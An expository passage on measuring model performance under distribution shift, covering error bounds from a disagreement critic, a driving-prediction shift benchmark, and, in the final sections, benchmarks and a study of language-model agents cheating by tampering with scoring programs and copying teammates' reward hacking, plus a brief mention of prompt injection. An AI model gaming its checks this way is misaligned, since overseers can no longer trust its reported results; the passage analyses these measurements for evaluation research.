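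The estimate works if confidence falls along with accuracy, but fails if the model is confidently wrong, as a colour-based model would be on the third set of digits. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues also prove that estimating accuracy from unlabelled data always requires some assumption about the shift.

A two-class example shows why. Suppose 30% of the new images look unlike anything in the training data, and the model is right on 90% of the others. The data doesn't determine the labels of the unfamiliar images, so the model could be right on all of them or none, and its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. Any method that returns a single number from the same data must be wrong for some of these possibilities. If the labels of familiar-looking images can change too, the range is even wider.

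Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper bound on the error instead. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on the old data and disagree with it on the new. For a model $h$ and a critic $h'$, the disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h,h')=\Pr_{\text{new}}[h\ne h']-\Pr_{\text{old}}[h\ne h']$$

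If the true labels $y^*$ take the critic's place, the two terms are the model's error rates in the new and old environments. The new error rate is therefore the old one plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. This quantity is unknown, but if the critic achieves at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels do, then

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h)\;\le\;\text{error}_{\text{old}}(h)+\Delta(h,h')$$

Suppose the model above has an error rate of 10% on the old data, and the best critic disagrees with it on 1% of old images and 22% of new ones. The discrepancy is 21 percentage points, and adding it to the 10% error rate gives a bound of 31%. Sampling error adds a margin of about four points at 95% confidence, with 5,000 images from each environment that were not used to train the critic.

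The bound depends on the assumption about the critic, which nobody can check without labels from the new environment. If the model is wrong on all the unfamiliar images, its true error rate is 37% and the discrepancy of the true labels is 27 points. That is more than the critic found, so the bound is too low. The critic can miss the larger discrepancy because its training got stuck or because it was too simple. Rosenfeld and Garg use a linear layer on top of the network's own features as the critic. They justify the assumption with their experiments on real shifts, where it held almost without exception.

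An unrestricted critic would make the assumption safe but the bound useless, since it could disagree with the network on every new image it can distinguish from the old ones. Limiting the critic serves the same purpose as limiting a reweighting adversary. The limit also complicates comparisons between models, because a network with richer features gives its critic more ways to disagree. That network can then have a higher bound than another without having a higher error rate.

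### Three stated shifts in driving data

A test environment is more informative if its designers state how it differs from the training data. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) provides such tests for models that predict where road users will go next, using about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. For each test, Navarro and colleagues scored every scene on one characteristic and held back about 15% of them.

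The first test holds back the scenes with the most road users irrelevant to the car. It then removes those road users, which ideally should not change the prediction. The second test holds back the scenes with the highest safety-relevance score, and the third holds back the scenes with unusual road layouts. Few scenes appear in more than one test set. The final error is the distance from the actual endpoint to the nearest of six predicted ones. Its average was 21%, 11% and 13% higher in the three tests, respectively, than on ordinary validation scenes.

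They summarize each model by two scores, both based on how many times smaller its errors are than a reference. For an error measure $m$, the basic ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{ref}}^{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{model}}^{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m_{\text{ref}}^{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{model}}^{\text{unseen}}}}$$

The reference for quality is a naive model that is given only the car's own past path. The reference for stability is the same model trained and tested on a random split. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three tests, along with each model's highest error on any set of held-back scenes.

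| Model | Quality | Stability | Highest final error | Highest collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 2.9 m | 6.6% |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 3.5 m | 3.2% |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 3.9 m | 7.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 5.5 m | 7.8% |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 | 12.8 m | 5.3% |

The two scores rank the models in nearly opposite orders. The naive model is by far the least accurate, and it is the most stable because it has little accuracy to lose. AutoBot loses the most accuracy under the shifts, but its predicted paths come too close to another road user's least often. A developer who wants a low loss after the shift should therefore decide whether distance or collisions matter more, then compare the losses themselves.

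The naive model's stability was above 1 because the unusual road layouts were mostly long, straight roads, on which its final error was 5% lower than on the validation scenes. This shows that held-back scenes are not always harder. Each model was also trained only once per test, so small differences in stability, such as that between 0.99 and 0.97, may be due to chance. Navarro and colleagues note that a car may meet shifts that the three characteristics don't cover.

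### A fixed suite for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, rarely know what situations users will put the agents in, so they often use fixed test suites instead. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The test scores each of 20 models by its average cheating rate over 25 scenarios.

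In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports scores ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that large is strong evidence that the models behave differently on these scenarios. Closer rankings are less certain. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 4.1%, but its confidence interval extends from 1.2% to 7.8%, close to Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0%.

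A model can have a low average cheating rate and still cheat often in one scenario. A score of 4.1% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one and almost never in the other 24. With 25 scenarios, the rate in the worst one can be up to 25 times the average. That puts GPT-6.2 Astra's worst rate at no more than about 20%, but it gives no useful limit for any model that scores 4% or more. Developers who expect one kind of task should look at the results for the most similar scenarios, and Faisal reports that results are available for each environment.

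Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that models don't memorize them in training, but developers who choose between versions of a model by their published scores would still be selecting on the test. The 25 scenarios are also not a random sample of the situations agents encounter, so the confidence intervals do not cover performance in new scenarios. Within the tracker, the ranking of models varies by hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which someone plants hostile instructions in the material an agent is working with.

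A change of situation can also sharply alter an agent's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record of earlier work, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen none. A low cheating rate measured on agents working alone is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a team.
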